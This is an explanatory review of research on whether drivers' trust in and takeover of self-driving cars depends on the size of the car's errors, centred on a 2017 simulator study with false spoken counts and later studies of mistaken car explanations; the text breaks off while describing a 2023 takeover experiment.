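# Do people trust a self-driving car according to the size of its errors?

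## Supervising a self-driving car, and three ways trust could follow its errors

People call a car self-driving if it steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long stretches of a trip. Most privately owned self-driving cars still need a person in the driver's seat to notice and correct their errors. Psychologists and engineers study how much people trust these cars and how a mistake affects that trust. One hypothesis is that people let small errors pass and respond only to big ones. Andersen, Köslich and colleagues tested this hypothesis in a short simulator study in 2017, *Do We Blindly Trust Self-Driving Cars?* If the hypothesis is right, human supervision would be weakest against errors that look minor but turn out to be serious.

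### What the person in the driver's seat has to do

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a human could). The level depends on how the system and the person divide the work. It applies to the feature in use, so the same car can run at Level 1 on one road and Level 3 in a highway traffic jam. The current standard, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), lists "self-driving" as a deprecated term, partly because it is less precise than these levels.

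At Level 2, or supervised automation, the system steers and controls speed but recognizes only some of what happens on the road. The driver has to look out for the rest, watch how the system performs, and brake or steer at once when it does something wrong. SAE gives the example of a driver who brakes after seeing that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve. In a chart for the general public, SAE (2022) tells people that they are driving whenever such a feature is on, even with their feet off the pedals. Someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver.

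At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all of the driving under limited conditions. The person may look away but must remain able to drive and receptive to an alert. SAE compares this receptivity to hearing a fire alarm without having watched it. When the system approaches its limits or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request ("request to intervene" in SAE's wording) and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also respond to an obvious breakdown such as a burst tire, even if no alert comes, but is not expected to notice a less obvious one, such as the glass having dropped out of a side mirror.

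Supervising is by far the more common of the two roles at the end of 2026. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is still a Level 2 system (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026), and the person at the wheel is responsible throughout. Tesla's fine print requires even the 93-year-old driver in its advertisement to watch the road (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026). Mercedes introduced Level 3 in 2022 for highway use at up to 95 km/h, and BMW did so in 2024 at up to 60 km/h, but both have since dropped it (Heise, *Autonomous Driving*). The technology was expensive and worked in only a few situations (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). Mercedes's newer system drives from door to door in cities but is still classed as Level 2 (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing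 Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027 (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026).

A takeover is the driver's resumption of control, by braking, steering or switching the system off. The system may request it, or the driver may decide to do it unprompted, as they must after a silent failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses "silent failure" for any failure that comes without an explicit alert. The system may have malfunctioned, reached a limit it cannot detect, or misread the scene, for instance by losing one edge of the lane and following some other marking on the road. SAE's term "system failure" is narrower, since it excludes temporary lapses of a Level 2 feature that result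 from the limits of its design. A car that drifts across a faded line may therefore be working as designed. "Silent failure" covers these lapses as well as malfunctions, because the driver has to correct the drift in either case.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. Beliefs about the car shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not turn into behavior. Reliance is the behavior, such as leaving the car in control or looking away from the road while it drives. Researchers mostly measure trust by asking for ratings and reliance by observing what people do.

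What drivers do can differ from how much they trust the car, because trust is only one influence on the decision to intervene. Lee and See also list workload, the effort of engaging the system, perceived risk, and confidence in one's own skill. Some people deliberately leave a machine alone to find out what it will do. A driver who has decided to intervene may also run out of time.

Suppose a woman is driving home late at night in heavy rain with a Level 2 system on, and the car strays close to the line in two consecutive bends. She would now rate her trust in it at three out of ten, down from eight. She leaves the system on anyway because she is tired, can hardly see the markings, and thinks the car will hold the lane better than she would. A record of the pedals and steering wheel would show no change in her reliance, since she did not intervene, but a record of her eye movements would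 show much less reliance, since she stopped glancing at her phone. Neither record would show how far her trust rating fell.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. Trust that exceeds the system's ability is overtrust, and Lee and See call trust that falls short of it "distrust." Whether a driver ought to lose trust after an error depends on what the error reveals. A driver whose trust doesn't change after a ten-centimeter wobble is well calibrated if the wobble is harmless and typical, but overtrusting if it is the first sign that the camera can no longer detect the lane. Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the car can do changes trust only a little.

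### Four things that "a larger error" can mean

The most literal measure is physical deviation, or how far the car's movement departs from the correct one. A car might drive forty centimeters off the center of its lane, or brake harder than the traffic requires. Mole and colleagues express deviation as an offset in yaw rate, the speed at which the car's heading turns. A constant offset in a bend makes the car turn a little too much or too little, so it drifts towards one edge.

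The same deviation can be trivial in one place and deadly in another. If a car drifts sideways at 0.3 meters per second and the line is 1.8 meters away, it will cross the line in six seconds. If the line is only 0.9 meters away, it will cross in three. Researchers call this the time to lane crossing, meaning the seconds until the car would leave its lane if nobody corrected it. Mole and colleagues stress that a driver's reaction time alone is a poor guide to safety. A driver who reacts in two seconds would take over with four seconds left in the first case but only one in the second.

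A car can also be wrong in what it tells the people inside. The car in the 2017 study announced how many other self-driving cars it had detected at an intersection, and for some participants the number was false. Such a statement can be badly wrong even while the car drives perfectly. The size of the error depends on the scale used. If there are five cars, "two" is off by three and "none" is off by five, so the second error is less than twice as large by count. But a listener may well consider it a different kind of error, because the car seems to have detected no cars at all rather than miscounted them. A false statement also doesn't have to damage trust in the driving. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which trust attaches to one component of a system, and a driver with highly specific trust could stop believing the announcements but still trust the steering.

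People often confuse how frequent errors are with how large they are. Ten drifts of ten centimeters and one drift of a meter add up to the same distance, but they are different experiences and probably have different causes. The distinction matters because Lee and See mention signs that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, which different studies have put anywhere between 60 and 90 percent. That would be a threshold in how often the automation works, so it wouldn't show whether a single error has to reach a certain size before it affects trust.

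### Three possible response curves

Let *e* be the size of an error on one scale, either deviation, danger or wrongness, and let *r* be the response to it, such as the drop in points on a trust rating or the share of drivers who take over. Three simple rules could connect *e* and *r*.

Under a threshold rule, there is no response below a certain value of *e* and a full response from that value upwards. Under a proportional rule, *r = k·e*, where the constant *k* sets the strength of the response. Diminishing sensitivity follows *r = k·e^b*, with *b* between 0 and 1, so each further unit of error adds less to the response than the one before. No psychological law dictates the constants. The table uses a threshold of 3 and a *b* of 0.5 (a square root), with *k* set so that all three rules give a response of 8 to the largest error.

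| Error *e* | Threshold at 3 | Proportional, *k* = 1 | Diminishing, *k* = 2.83, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.66 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |

Data that favor a threshold would be flat, then jump, then be flat again. People would respond to errors of 1 and 2 as they do to no error, and would respond to 4 as they do to 8. Both flat stretches are necessary, because a curve that is only low at one end and high at the other fits all three rules. In Lee and See's terms, such a driver has no resolution on either side of the jump. A proportional response would double whenever the error doubled. Under diminishing sensitivity, doubling the error multiplies the response by only about 1.4. The first unit of error lowers trust by 2.83 points, while the four units between 4 and 8 lower it by a total of 2.34. That is close to the reverse of the 2017 hypothesis,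 since the smallest error already lowers trust by more than a third as much as the largest.

An experiment with only two sizes of error can hardly distinguish the threshold from the proportional rule. If the errors are 1 and 8 and the response is the share of people who brake, the threshold predicts that nobody brakes at the small error, while the proportional rule predicts that one person in eight does. But in a group of sixteen, there is about a 12 percent chance that nobody would brake at the small error even under the proportional rule.

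A group's average trust can fall in proportion to the size of an error even when no individual's does. Suppose eight drivers have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 8, and each loses the same amount of trust when an error reaches their threshold, but none when it is smaller. An error of 1 affects one driver, an error of 4 affects four, and an error of 8 affects all eight, so the average loss of trust is proportional to the error. To detect a threshold in one person, a researcher has to show that person errors of several sizes and account for the possibility that earlier errors may already have changed how they feel about the car.

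### The hypothesis in three parts

Andersen and colleagues hypothesize that "participants will overlook lesser errors, and only recognize larger ones". They infer that people will therefore not take control when a lesser error occurs, and may end up in danger. This claim implies a threshold, but doesn't give its value or define a "lesser" error. It also conflates trust, perception and action. The paper's title asks about trust, but the first half of the hypothesis is about perception and the second half is about action.

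This question is easier to test in three parts, which are whether the driver notices the error, whether trust falls because of it, and whether the driver takes back control. Each could depend on the error's size in a different way. Drivers might notice only errors above some threshold, if a drift of a few centimeters is too slight to see or feel, while their trust might fall in proportion to the errors they do notice. At any given moment a driver either takes over or doesn't, so this response must have some kind of step. It remains to be found where that step lies and whether it depends on how far the car deviates or on how dangerous the situation is.

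Whether a driver noticed an error, lost trust in the car, or acted are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. The woman in the rain noticed the error and lost trust but did not act. Another driver might brake because an intersection looks crowded, without noticing any mistake by the car. The difference matters to carmakers because an alert can help a driver who misses small errors, but it adds little for one who has seen them and judged them harmless, and it may do nothing for one who has seen them and assumed the car was right.

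When the error is in what the car says, even the right answer to the third question is unclear. Taking over from a car that is leaving its lane corrects the error, but braking does not correct a false count of the traffic. Braking then makes sense only if the driver infers that whatever caused the false count may also be affecting the steering.

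## The 2017 experiment behind the hypothesis

The idea for the experiment came from research on robots that guide people out of buildings. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found that people followed a guide robot during a mock fire even when they had just watched it lose its way. Andersen and colleagues wanted to know whether people are as trusting on an ordinary drive, and how wrong a car's information can be before the person in it brakes.

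### A two-minute ride

Seventy-three people took part in the experiment. They rode in a driving simulator for one minute and 57 seconds, and the simulated car drove itself throughout. Participants knew they could take control at any point. Most were students (88 percent) and men (79 percent), and about four in five had experience with programming or robotics.

The ride had three events. At an intersection, the car met six other cars, four of which had human drivers. Next, a pedestrian crossed the road. At a second intersection, the car met five other cars, all self-driving, and went through without slowing down because it could coordinate with them.

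Fifteen people rode in a silent car. For the other 58, a synthetic voice commented throughout on what the car was doing and why. The commentary was the same for all of them until the second intersection, where the voice said how many self-driving cars the system had detected. Fifteen of these 58 people heard the correct number, five, while 16 heard "two" and 27 heard "zero". Andersen and colleagues do not explain why so many more people heard "zero".

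Afterwards each participant answered a fixed set of interview questions, which presumably produced the figures on who had noticed the false number. Andersen and colleagues report no trust ratings. They conclude that people trust the car even when they shouldn't, but they infer that trust from the fact that participants didn't brake.

The voice made no clear difference to braking at the first two events. At the first intersection, nobody braked in the silent car and two of the 58 people in talking cars did. When the pedestrian crossed, two of 15 braked in the silent car and seven of 58 in the talking ones. Andersen and colleagues think this is because the car visibly slowed down, often before the participants had seen the pedestrian, so they didn't need a voice to know it was responding. At the second intersection the car kept its speed, so they didn't have that cue.

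### Who braked and who noticed

Andersen and colleagues report percentages rather than counts, so each count in the table is reconstructed as the whole number of people closest to the reported percentage. The paper gives 54.33 percent for braking in the silent car, which is impossible with 15 people. Eight people would be 53.33 percent, so the figure is probably a typing error. The last column is the number of people who braked minus the number who noticed and braked.

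| Number the car announced | People | Braked | Noticed the error | Braked, of those who noticed | Braked, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (silent car) | 15 | 8 (53%) | – | – | – |
| Five (correct) | 15 | 3 (20%) | – | – | – |
| Two | 16 | 2 (12.5%) | 7 (44%) | 2 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Zero | 27 | 20 (74%) | 18 (67%) | 16 of 18 | 4 of 9 |

Andersen and colleagues compared the groups with chi-square tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This estimate is the p-value, and by convention a difference is significant if p is below 0.05. Recalculating the tests from the rebuilt counts gives values close to the printed ones in most cases, which is some evidence that the counts are right.

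The results support the part of the hypothesis about action well. Of the 16 people who heard "two", 14 left the car in control, about the same share as among those who heard the correct number (p ≈ 0.57). Of the 27 who heard "zero", 20 braked. A difference as large as the one between "two" and "zero" would occur by chance about once in ten thousand experiments.

The experiment gives less support to the part of the hypothesis about perception, that people overlook smaller errors and notice larger ones. Nine of the 16 people who heard "two" missed the error, compared with nine of the 27 who heard "zero". This difference of 23 percentage points is not statistically significant (the paper gives p = 0.148), but the groups are too small to show that the two errors were equally easy to notice. The data are compatible with anything from a slight difference in the opposite direction to one of about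 50 points in the predicted direction. An experiment would need roughly 70 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 23 points.

Even if that difference is real, it explains little of the difference in braking. If the people who heard "two" had noticed the error as often as those who heard "zero", but had otherwise behaved as they actually did, about three of the 16 would have braked instead of two. If they had noticed it as often as they actually did, but had responded like the people who heard "zero", about ten would have braked. Most of the gap therefore comes from what people did after noticing the error or failing to notice it, so "overlooking", the central word in the hypothesis, poorly describes the difference between the groups.

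This conclusion depends on very few people. Five of the seven who noticed the smaller error did not brake, compared with two of the 18 who noticed the larger one. The paper reports p = 0.001, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.007 on the reconstructed counts. If two of those five people had braked, p would rise to about 0.11 and the difference would no longer be significant.

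The figures on noticing also come from what people said after the ride, when they already knew whether they had braked. People who had braked may have been more likely to report noticing a mistake than people who had not. In research on evacuation robots, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 81 percent of the people they asked said that following the robot meant they trusted it. They interpret these answers as people inferring their trust afterward from what they had done. If some participants in the car inferred what they had noticed in the same way, the link between noticing and braking is weaker than it appears in the table.

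### The silent car

More than half of the people in the silent car braked at the second intersection, although they had heard nothing false. Of those who heard "zero", an announcement that missed every car at the intersection, 74 percent braked, but the difference is not significant (p is about 0.17 on the rebuilt counts).

Whether the false "zero" caused people to brake depends on the comparison. The people who heard "five" are the better control group, because their ride differed only in the number announced. Far more people braked after "zero" than after "five" (p is about 0.001), which is hard to explain by anything except the number. The silent car is the better comparison for a designer deciding whether to give a car a voice. The correct announcement seems to have calmed people who would otherwise have braked, though that difference also narrowly misses significance (the paper gives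 p = 0.053). Hearing "zero" may have done little more than remove this reassurance.

People who heard "two" braked less often than those in the silent car (2 of 16 against 8 of 15, p ≈ 0.015). So a car that left out three of the five vehicles in front of it kept people about as calm as a car that counted them all. This is the most worrying result in the study, and it doesn't depend on what people remembered noticing. If a confident voice reassures people whether or not its number is right, adding such a voice to a car could make them less ready to intervene just when the car's information is wrong.

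Andersen and colleagues also argue that too much detail can cause smaller errors to go undetected. Their experiment couldn't test this, because every talking car gave the same amount of detail, with only the number changed, and the silent car made no statements that could contain an error. They would have needed to put the same false number in a short commentary and a detailed one, then compare how many people noticed it.

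### "Two" and "zero" as sizes of error

Even in the lesser error, the car failed to count 60 percent of the self-driving cars at the intersection, which is not a small mistake. No participant heard it announce "four," which would have better tested whether people overlook minor errors.

Braking rates were 20 percent after the correct announcement, which omitted no cars, 12.5 percent after "two", which omitted three, and 74 percent when five were omitted. The rate changed little at first and then rose steeply, as expected if people respond to a threshold. If braking had instead risen in proportion to the number of cars omitted, about 52 percent of people should have braked after "two". In that case, assuming the other two rates are accurate, two or fewer of the 16 people would brake by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. This is fairly strong evidence against a response proportional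 to the number of cars omitted.

But participants may not have judged the errors on this scale. If "zero" seemed four times as wrong to them as "two", a proportional response would lead only about a third of people to brake after "two". Two in 16 would then be slightly unusual, occurring by chance about 6 percent of the time.

"Zero" could well have seemed that much worse. A listener has to count several moving cars in a few seconds and remember what the voice said to catch the error in "two", but only has to see a single self-driving car to catch the error in "zero". "Two" is also easier to excuse. The listener might suppose, for example, that the car mentions only the vehicles that matter to its route, but that doesn't explain why it would register nothing while traffic crosses in front of it.

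An experiment could separate the size of the error from its kind by changing the number of cars. At an intersection with ten self-driving cars, "five" is off by as much as "zero" was in 2017. If most people braked on hearing "five", the number of missing cars would explain their reaction. If they braked only on hearing "zero", they would be reacting to a car that seems blind, and the 2017 result would be weak evidence of how people respond to errors of increasing size.

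It is also unclear how participants understood the false number. The voice announced the number of self-driving cars, and earlier in the ride the car had met vehicles with human drivers. Suppose a woman hears "zero", believes it, and sees five cars approaching. She concludes that people are driving all five and that none of them can coordinate with her car, which isn't slowing down, so she brakes. In the study, her braking would count as a loss of trust in the car, even though she braked because she trusted the announcement. Reasoning like hers might explain why four people braked after "zero" without noticing an error. It can't fully explain the result, because "two" would leave three human drivers at the intersection, and hardly anyone braked after hearing that. Andersen and colleagues do not say how participants could tell which cars were self-driving.

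### Whether braking was the right response

The simulated car drove well in all four versions of the ride, and its only mistake was in what it said. Andersen and colleagues still say that the people who braked after noticing the false "zero" acted correctly. But when they discuss the silent car, they warn that suddenly braking in the middle of the same intersection would force the car off its expected route and probably create a dangerous situation. The traffic was the same in both cases, so braking after "zero" was as dangerous as braking in the silent car.

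Their view has some merit. They used the false numbers to imitate a sensor malfunction, and a system that has failed to detect five cars may drive into one of them. Braking before the intersection is a sensible precaution for someone who suspects such a failure, even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

On the other hand, the participant had just watched the car handle an intersection and a pedestrian without trouble. It had then entered a second intersection and was passing between the other cars as if it had detected them. A participant who gave more weight to the driving than to the speech had good reason to, and would have been right in this simulator. The study recorded only whether people braked, not where or how hard, so nobody can say how many of the 20 people who braked after "zero" made the ride safer and how many made it more dangerous.

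The 14 people who sat still after hearing "two" may have overtrusted the announcements, but not braking is weak evidence of that, because this system could drive through the intersection.

### The reasons people gave

One participant who noticed the mistake and didn't act said, "I trust the programming more than the voice". Lee and See call this functional specificity. It may come more easily to people with experience in programming or robotics, which most of these participants had.

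Another said, "It's a machine, it must know best". This answer is much more troubling, because the person disregarded evidence that the machine did not know best. Both people appear in the data as having noticed an error and left the car in control. Neither would have learned anything new from a warning that the car had miscounted.

Participants who missed the error often attributed this to how well the car had done until then. One said, "Earlier, it knew exactly what was where", and several said they had stopped listening closely. They already trusted the car, so they paid less attention to it and missed evidence that might have lowered their trust. Failing to notice an error would then be partly a form of reliance, which makes it harder to treat noticing as a separate step that comes before trust.

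Less than two minutes of good driving was also enough to produce this effect. Andersen and colleagues consider it very unrealistic to expect the same participants to notice an error after a long ride. They say that their young, male, technically trained sample may also have introduced error. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a later study of mistaken explanations, had 232 participants, 74 percent of them women.

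### When something is at stake

Nobody in the simulator could get hurt, and Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that real danger might have changed the results. Some researchers would say that without danger there was no trust to measure. In *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (2021), Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker review theories of trust and argue that people need trust only where there is a risk, or where they believe there is one. They add that in the few experiments on the subject, risk changed how people behaved toward automation.

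The evacuation study came closer to real danger. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led volunteers to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. With others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was pointing toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

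All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, and half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In Wagner and colleagues' later account, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail either followed it or stood by it, and most of them reported recognizing its mistake. All 13 who had not seen it fail also followed it or stood by it. The five people who noticed that "two" was wrong and did not brake behaved similarly, but they were a much smaller share of the participants in their experiment.

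Robinette and colleagues also had the robot make errors during the emergency itself. Volunteers began to question it when its mistakes were obvious, but when it directed them to a dark room with no visible exit, most still didn't leave the way they had come in. That is a very large error for a guide. If size alone determined whether people act, these volunteers should have responded at least as strongly as the people whose car reported "zero".

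Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations. People may have regarded the robot's wandering as irrelevant to how it would behave in a fire. Some treated the smoke as part of an experiment or did not feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot, so they may not have realized they had a choice. This differs greatly from the car experiment, where participants knew from the start that they could brake. People also seem to follow evacuation robots at very high rates in general. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that about 95 percent did so in an experiment with 112 people. So when people follow a robot that has made mistakes, the reason may have more to do with how they behave when an alarm sounds than with how they judge mistakes.

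The same research group got the opposite result online. Wagner and colleagues describe experiments in which people could choose a robot to guide them through a maze. In one version, they stood to lose a one-dollar bonus if the robot guided them badly. In another, their character would die unless they found the exit in time. After a single failure, decisions to follow the robot fell by 30 percent when money was at stake and by 50 percent when the character's life was. The stakes also affected how closely people's behavior matched their stated trust. Those playing for money said they had lost trust in the robot, but many kept using it because they thought a bad guide was better than none.

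Wagner and colleagues define the risk of trusting someone or something as the size of the possible loss multiplied by the probability of being let down, and say that a person declines to trust when this risk exceeds what they are willing to bear. Under this rule, an error can change behavior by raising the person's estimate of that probability, and higher stakes can change it by raising the loss, even if the error stays the same.

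To apply the rule to the car with invented numbers, suppose a driver brakes whenever the risk is above 1. After hearing "two", he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the car will mishandle the intersection. After hearing "zero", he thinks there is a 30 percent chance. If a simulated crash counts as a loss of 5 to him, the risk is 0.5 after "two" and 1.5 after "zero", so he brakes only after "zero". If a crash counts as a loss of 15, the risks are 1.5 and 4.5, and he brakes after both. His confidence in the car falls gradually as the error grows, but he brakes only when the risk passes a threshold, and a smaller error is enough to pass it when a crash would be worse. The people who let "two" pass in 2017 might therefore not have done so in traffic. This remains a prediction, because Wagner and colleagues note that how the size of a loss affects trust in a robot is still an open question.

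Four of the five researchers from the 2017 study used the simulator again to test whether stakes affect trust. Pedersen, Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Simulations and Self-Driving Cars*, assigned 121 people to six conditions and compared ordinary simulated rides with rides that had real-life consequences. As before, participants could take control at any time. They trusted the car significantly less when there were consequences (p = .014). Pedersen and colleagues do not specify the consequences in their abstract, and the result they report there is about the stakes, not the size of the car's errors.

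The finding suggests that the 2017 braking rates are a poor guide to what people would do on a road, and that the experiment probably made people seem more passive than they are. It doesn't show whether the difference between "two" and "zero" would shrink, as in the invented example, or whether people would brake more often after every announcement, including a correct one. In the second case, they would be more cautious but no better at telling a sound car from a faulty one.

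## Later tests of errors in what the car says or shows

Both false counts in the 2017 experiment were large errors. *What Did My Car Say?*, an online experiment by Robert Kaufman and three colleagues, tested a smaller one. Participants watched 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated car that explained, aloud and on its dashboard, what it was doing and why. The car drove lawfully and well in every video the researchers analyzed, and only its explanation varied.

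### A wrong reason and a wrong action

When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the low-error version, the car correctly said it was braking but gave a cyclist as the reason. In the high-error version, it said it was merging right because of a cyclist, so both the action and the reason were wrong.

Each participant saw nine scenes in all three versions and answered four questions after every video. Three questions asked for ratings from 0 to 10, and the fourth asked whether they would rather rely on the car in that situation or take control. Kaufman and colleagues converted these choices to the same scale, so a score of 3.65 means people chose the car about 37 percent of the time.

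| Average score | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action | Share of the total drop due to the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 | 59% |
| Choosing to rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 | 60% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 | 78% |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 | 64% |

The smaller error made all four measures worse, and the larger error made them worse still (p < 0.001 for every comparison). This contradicts the strongest version of the 2017 hypothesis, in which lesser errors have no effect. It also counts against a single threshold that everyone shares, because with such a threshold the smaller error should have had either no effect or the same effect as the larger one. The averages could still hide thresholds that differ from person to person.

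The wrong reason alone did more than half of the damage, which looks like diminishing sensitivity. If a wrong reason counts as one unit of error and a wrong reason plus a wrong action as two, the exponent *b* is about 0.76 for comfort and 0.36 for satisfaction. But nobody knows whether a wrong action is the same size of error as a wrong reason, and the pattern depends on how one measures the response. The wrong reason reduced the share of people choosing the car from 37 to 24 percent, and adding the wrong action reduced it to 16 percent. Each drop was about a third of the share before it, so in proportional terms the second mistake did as much damage as the first.

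### Why people did not overlook the smaller error

These participants had a much better chance of noticing a mistake than the people in the 2017 simulator, who heard one false number after more than a minute of correct commentary. They watched the same scene three times, each time with a different explanation that they had to rate. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have affected the ratings. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a lesser error on people who are checking for errors, but provides little evidence of how often they would notice one on an ordinary drive.

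Kaufman and colleagues also didn't ask who had noticed each error, which could greatly affect how trust varies with error size. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment unrelated to cars, people judged an AI model's written reasoning and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 3.23 when the reasoning was sound and 3.12 among people who missed an error in it, but 1.99 among people who spotted the error. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect, and the false counts of 2017 were also omissions.

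If the same holds in cars, a larger error could lower average trust only because more people notice it. Suppose everyone who notices an error loses three points of comfort, whatever its size, and nobody else loses any. If 37 percent of people noticed the wrong reason and 63 percent noticed the wrong action and reason together, average comfort would fall by 1.11 and 1.89 points, almost exactly the drops observed.

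Each participant watched 18 videos with false explanations, but despite the lower ratings, their overall trust in autonomous vehicles was about the same afterward as before. The only significant change was that they felt they understood less well why such a car makes its decisions.

### Danger in the scene and danger in the statement

A false statement can also be alarming because of what it implies. Kaufman and colleagues sorted the wrong action statements by whether the car would have crashed if it had done what it announced. Confidence in the driving and satisfaction were each about half a point lower when the statement implied a crash. Comfort was also slightly lower, but the difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07), and the choice to rely on the car didn't change. They suspect that so few people were willing to rely on the car after any error of this kind that the share could hardly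 drop further.

Participants also rated how risky each scene was and how difficult it would be to drive. They were less comfortable with the car in riskier scenes and less willing to rely on it. They were more willing to rely on it in more difficult scenes, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves.

The smaller error reduced comfort more in scenes rated as difficult (p < 0.05) but less in scenes rated as risky (p < 0.001), while the effect of the larger error didn't depend on either rating. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people react to a large error regardless of context but judge a smaller one by what it might mean in the situation. That fits the result for difficulty but doesn't explain why the smaller error had less effect in risky scenes. People may already be uneasy in risky scenes, even when the explanation is accurate, and so have less comfort to lose.

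The pattern may also be a statistical artifact. Risk and difficulty were closely correlated (0.69) across only 24 scenes, and a model can easily show opposite effects for two measures that mostly rise and fall together. A study would have to vary risk and difficulty separately to find out.

### Should a wrong explanation lower trust in the driving?

Kaufman and colleagues were most surprised that people lost confidence in the car's driving, even though the car drove identically in all three versions. Unlike the participant in 2017 who trusted the programming more than the voice, most people in this experiment don't seem to have separated the two.

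Whether they were mistaken depends on how the car is built. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, describes three ways to connect a talking assistant to the driving system. The assistant may only observe what the car does, receive some information from the driving system, or be part of the model that drives. According to Hardin, most assistants studied so far are separate from the driving system, although many look and sound as if they were the car itself.

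An assistant that only observes could call a pedestrian a cyclist even though the driving system had classified the pedestrian correctly, so the mistake would be poor evidence about the driving. The same mistake by an assistant built into the driving model could reveal a real fault. Passengers normally can't tell which kind of assistant they are hearing. Separate voices for driving and entertainment may not help. Hardin cites an experiment in which they made no significant difference to trust.

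The confusion could also make people trust a car too much. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that confidence gained from good advice might influence how much people rely on the driving, and that a single trust rating may not separate trust in the advice from trust in the driving. A driver whose assistant always finds the best route might watch the road less, even though route planning has nothing to do with detecting pedestrians.

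Errors on a display can be better evidence about the driving than errors in speech, if the display shows what the car's cameras have detected. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), people watched clips of real drives that stopped just before a minor mishap. They rated a mishap as more likely, and more dangerous, when the car's display showed computer-vision errors. Because the clips were real recordings, those with display errors may also have looked riskier for other reasons.

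### More frequent errors and the wish to take over

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, varied the number of errors in the car's explanations, not their size. Thirty-nine people wore a virtual reality headset and took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, one of the 22 spoken explanations contained an error, such as calling a car a van. On another, 12 of the 24 explanations contained errors. For example, the car called a pedestrian a cyclist and said that a green traffic light was switched off. On the third ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal any errors. They used "road user" for a pedestrian and "vehicle" for everything from a bicycle to a car. The researchers edited the errors into the explanations, and the car drove correctly throughout.

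People were more anxious on the ride where half of the explanations were wrong than on the ride with one error. Their anxiety averaged 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.79 (p = 0.01). They also pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe 4.9 times per ride, compared with 1.6. But their agreement with a statement that they had felt like taking over was not significantly higher (3.87 compared with 3.31, p = 0.61).

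Omeiza and colleagues suggest that anxious passengers may have doubted their own ability to handle the situation, or still trusted the car overall. One passenger said the false explanations made them slightly anxious and likely to want control, but that they still felt safe. The passengers' role may also have mattered, because the simulated car was Level 4, which doesn't need a human driver, and the researchers didn't allow anyone to take over.

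It is also quite possible that the wish to take over did rise. The increase was half a point on a scale where people differed widely, and an experiment with 39 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. When passengers described the rides in their own words, seven mentioned taking over after the ride with many errors and two after the ride with one error. Mentions of anxiety rose similarly, from two to eight. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can become more anxious without wanting control.

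Omeiza and colleagues interpret these results as signs of two possible thresholds. Anxiety might increase sharply once errors become frequent enough, and passengers might tolerate errors that the car discloses, without wanting to take over, up to some point. The experiment tested only two error rates, 5 and 50 percent, so it couldn't locate either threshold or rule out a steady rise in anxiety with each additional error. Either threshold would concern the frequency of errors, not their size.

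Passengers were no more anxious on the ride with one error than on the ride with vague explanations (2.79 and 2.81). Perhaps they missed a single error among 21 correct explanations, or forgave it. The detailed explanations may also have reassured them enough to offset the error.

### When people could actually take over

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) let people actually take over from the car, rather than just say they wanted to. Thirty-seven people completed the experiment in a simulated Level 3 car. They worked on a word puzzle while the car drove on a motorway, and they could take control whenever they liked, though the car never asked them to.

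On one ride, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's screens while it overtook another vehicle, and nothing alerted the driver to this. On another, a ransomware message addressed to the participant by name appeared during the same maneuver and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. The automation drove properly in both cases.

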